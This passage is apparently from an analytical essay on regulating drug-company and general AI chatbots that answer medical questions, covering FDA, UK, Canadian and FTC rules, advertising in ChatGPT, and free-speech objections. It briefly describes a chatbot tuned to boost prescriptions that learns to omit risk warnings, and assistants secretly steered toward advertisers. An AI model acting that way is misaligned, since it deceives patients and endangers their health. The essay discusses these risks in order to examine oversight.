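Selecting sentences across a whole conversation causes a different problem, because someone who asks only about benefits may read A, B and C and never see D. RAPS reported that the FDA objected to the same kind of omission in Simone Biles's television interview. The company could make this problem worse, without writing anything misleading, by tuning the chatbot to increase the number of people who ask their doctors for Drug Q. The chatbot would then learn to choose whichever sentences have that effect, and D is unlikely to be one of them.

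Some of this is easy to fix. The software could add D whenever it prints A, B or C for the first time in a conversation, and ask about previous heart attacks before printing A. Reviewers could also approve pairs of questions and answers instead of answers alone. They could run 1,000 common questions through the chatbot rather than read every possible pair. At five minutes per reply, this would take about 83 hours, or roughly two weeks for one person. They would still miss replies to unusual questions and have to repeat much of the work whenever the matching program changed.

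### A drug company's own chatbot

A drug company that uses a chatbot to promote its drug is responsible for the chatbot's output, much as it is for a brochure. The usual rules apply, including the ban on misleading labeling and the requirement for fair balance. Voluntary codes partly overlap with these rules, among them the US trade association PhRMA's principles on consumer advertising, which Chambers' *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2026* (2026) lists.

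The rules are hard to apply to AI models. A company can file a brochure when the brochure is first used, but a chatbot that writes new text has no finished piece to file. The FDA's guidance on submitting interactive promotional media is about a decade old, according to AgencyIQ. Jason Cober, the former OPDP project manager, said in March 2026 that the agency had issued no guideline on using AI in promotion, so companies had to infer its views, Eglovitch reported.

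The FDA has at least announced that it intends to act. The September 2025 fact sheet from HHS, the US health department, lists "AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions" under "social media promotional activities", so it seems to apply to chatbots that promote something. The fact sheet doesn't specify what a company would have to file or how the FDA would judge a reply that only one person has read. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA's Direct-to-Consumer Advertising "Crackdown"* expects the wider campaign to affect advertising agencies, influencers and social media platforms as well as drug makers.

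Health Answers shows that it can be hard to tell what counts as promotion. Pfizer says the product is independent of its drug business and the answers are not its opinions. But STAT found that the product links to PfizerForAll, a Pfizer service that connects people with telehealth providers who can prescribe Pfizer drugs, and carries a notice that the company may earn a fee from links. An answer about migraine that names no drug may count as disease awareness, which falls under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If the answer recommends a Pfizer drug, the company will have trouble arguing that the answer has nothing to do with selling that drug.

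The UK industry's code authority, the PMCPA, says that using AI doesn't relieve a company of any of its responsibilities. Its statement, last revised in June 2025, is about AI that helps review promotion, and says that AI alone can't replace the named signatory's certificate. A signatory could certify every answer in a library, but text that a model writes after the user asks has no final form to certify beforehand. The second and third designs therefore seem not to fit the present rule for promotional material. If someone complains, the authority's panel may consider how well the company governed its use of AI.

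Canadian law defines an advertisement broadly enough to include a chatbot's reply. The definition covers "any representation by any means whatever" that directly or indirectly promotes the sale of a drug, according to Ad Standards' *DTCA Checklist* (2026). Ad Standards, an industry self-regulator, reviews consumer drug advertising before use, and PAAB, the pre-clearance board, reviews material for health professionals.

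PAAB's announcements on AI have mostly been about its own work as a reviewer. On May 1, 2025, it began testing an AI review model on live files from clients who had agreed to take part, starting with patient materials (PAAB, 2025). It has also formed a working group on AI in drug marketing that includes staff from Bayer, AstraZeneca, Roche and GSK, so companies that want to use these tools will help shape the advice about them. These announcements don't settle how PAAB would approve a system that writes a new answer for each doctor.

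### A general assistant answering a medical question

Developers of general AI assistants usually don't sell drugs, so the rules on drug promotion mostly don't apply to them. The law firm Mintz (March 2023) asked whether the FDA could regulate chatbots' medical answers and who would be liable for harm. The first question is still open more than three years later. The FDA can regulate software that counts as a medical device, but its August 2026 paper doesn't specify which chatbots qualify.

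States have started to act, which Payne (2026), in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, takes as a sign of a growing gap in federal oversight. In May 2026, Pennsylvania used its rules about practicing medicine without a license to sue Character Technologies over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (2026). A user of the company's service had created the chatbot, which makes it harder to determine who made the claim. The licensing rules suit a chatbot that poses as a doctor better than one that openly says it is software but gives the wrong dose.

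Private lawsuits could also make developers pay for serious harm. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (VanDruff, Schneider and Cahill, 2026) reports that parents and former users have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT failed to prevent suicidal thoughts. But lawsuits are unlikely to do much about a missing warning if nobody is hurt badly enough to sue.

The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices. Its test for deception resembles the FDA's idea of net impression. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect the consumer's decisions. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. It says that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs", as quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive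 steering of AI products and services*. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal is therefore likely to deceive consumers.

The FTC believes that hallucinations come from the limits of the technology and don't by themselves raise a Section 5 concern, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026). Under the proposal, the FTC could object if an assistant favored Drug Q because the drug's maker had secretly paid for that, but leaving out the liver tests by mistake would not by itself be a violation, even though the patient would face the same danger. Under drug law, however, an advertisement can misbrand a drug even if the company meant well.

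In a more political part of the proposal, the FTC (2026) argues that Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to alter their models' outputs and that federal law overrides it where the two conflict. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) urged the FTC to drop the proposed statement, which they say rests on the flawed premise that AI outputs are inherently neutral and reliable. The error rates in tests of medical answers support their objection about reliability.

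### A general assistant that carries advertising

An AI assistant that carries advertisements shows two kinds of claim on one screen, the advertisement and the assistant's own answer. The advertiser is responsible for the advertisement, and if it promotes a prescription drug, the drug maker must follow the FDA's rules. The assistant's developer is responsible for the answer, and the rules for it are still uncertain.

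OpenAI's policies separate advertisements from ChatGPT's answers. Its *Ad policies* allow limited healthcare advertising in ChatGPT with OpenAI's prior approval, so a private company does a kind of pre-clearance that Congress mostly bars the FDA from requiring. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that advertisements don't influence answers and don't appear near topics such as health during the test. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* reports that OpenAI dropped its blanket exclusion of medical advice in April 2026. Advertisements remain blocked from conversations about a user's own health, so even an approved health insurer can't advertise to someone describing symptoms.

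OpenAI could back up its promise with a fairly simple experiment. It could ask ChatGPT the same 10,000 questions with advertising on and off, and have judges who don't know which is which count how often the answers favor an advertiser. A difference would be evidence of steering, and the FTC's proposal would apply if users didn't know about the steering. Steering could also implicate the drug maker, because the federal advertising rules cover material that a manufacturer causes someone else to issue.

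The separation can fail even if the answers stay independent. If an advertisement for a migraine drug follows an accurate answer about migraine treatments, the answer may look like a recommendation for that drug. The advertiser has approved its advertisement and the developer has tested its model, but nobody has reviewed the two together. Keeping drug advertisements away from health questions prevents this, but the developer gives up the placements that drug companies would pay most for. Whether the policy lasts will probably depend on how much money the developer needs.

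### The case against copying drug review

Critics have good reasons to doubt that drug review can be a model for AI. Most subjects have nothing like a drug's approved label to check claims against. Choosing a reference on the causes of the First World War, for example, would mean choosing a side, and the company or government that chose it would have a great deal of power over what people read.

This rules out claim-by-claim approval for most of what people ask. The problem is smaller for some high-stakes questions, where an official text already exists. A tenant's question about a deposit has an answer in the local housing law, and a driver can check a used car against the maker's recall notices. A housing charity could keep a library of approved answers, much as a drug company does. For questions about the First World War, judges could still check quotations and dates, and mark down an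 answer that presents one historian's view as settled. But approval by testing also needs judges to agree on what a good answer is, so it will work worst on the subjects where people disagree most.

Free speech is a more serious objection in the United States. The digital rights group EFF (2026) opposes even the FTC's proposal. It argues that the agency would be deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that this is a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before anyone has heard it. EFF says requiring disclaimers would add to the problem.

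The First Amendment protects advertising less than most speech, but the government still has trouble regulating it. Limits on commercial speech must pass the *Central Hudson* test, and in *United States v. Caronia* (2012) an appeals court protected truthful statements about unapproved uses of a drug. Latham & Watkins expects a First Amendment challenge to the FDA's planned rule on broadcast advertisements. HHS replies that the rule only requires factual statements that drug companies already have to make in their advertising. That argument is reasonable for a company selling a drug, but it does little to justify regulating a chatbot's answers about politics or history, which don't advertise a product.

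Most of the six controls don't need a government censor, though. A developer that checks its own product before releasing it doesn't restrain anyone else's speech. Courts can also hold a company liable after harm occurs, without anyone approving the answer first. And if a developer advertises that its health answers are 99% accurate, that is a promotional claim, so the FTC's ordinary test for deception applies. Government approval of a general assistant before release would be much harder to defend. The FDA's August paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers even for medical devices.

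The third objection is that heavy review suppresses useful answers. Medibot was probably safe because it could say so little. Drug companies publish advertisements that follow the rules but tell doctors almost nothing. A developer penalized only for misleading answers has the same reason to be vague.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about their medicines. A library chatbot answers 600 of them and misleads three, while a freer assistant answers all 1,000 and misleads 20. The library chatbot gives 17 fewer misleading answers but also 383 fewer good ones (597 instead of 980), so about 23 good answers are lost for each misleading one prevented. That trade is worth making for questions about doses for infants, where one mistake can kill, but not for questions about whether to take a pill with food.

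Review should be stricter where the danger is greater. The FDA's discussion paper does this with two scales, one for how far the software directs or takes action and one for how much harm a wrong output could cause. For similar reasons, Australia requires advertisers to get permission before mentioning serious diseases. To apply this approach, a general assistant would first have to identify the dangerous questions, and it will sometimes fail.

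How strict to be also depends on what the other 400 people do when the library can't help them. Some will call a pharmacist, and others will guess or ask a worse chatbot. The FDA asks whether manufacturers should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, which may be a late appointment with a specialist or no care at all. A drug company's review committee never has to make that comparison, because patients lose little when the committee rejects a brochure.
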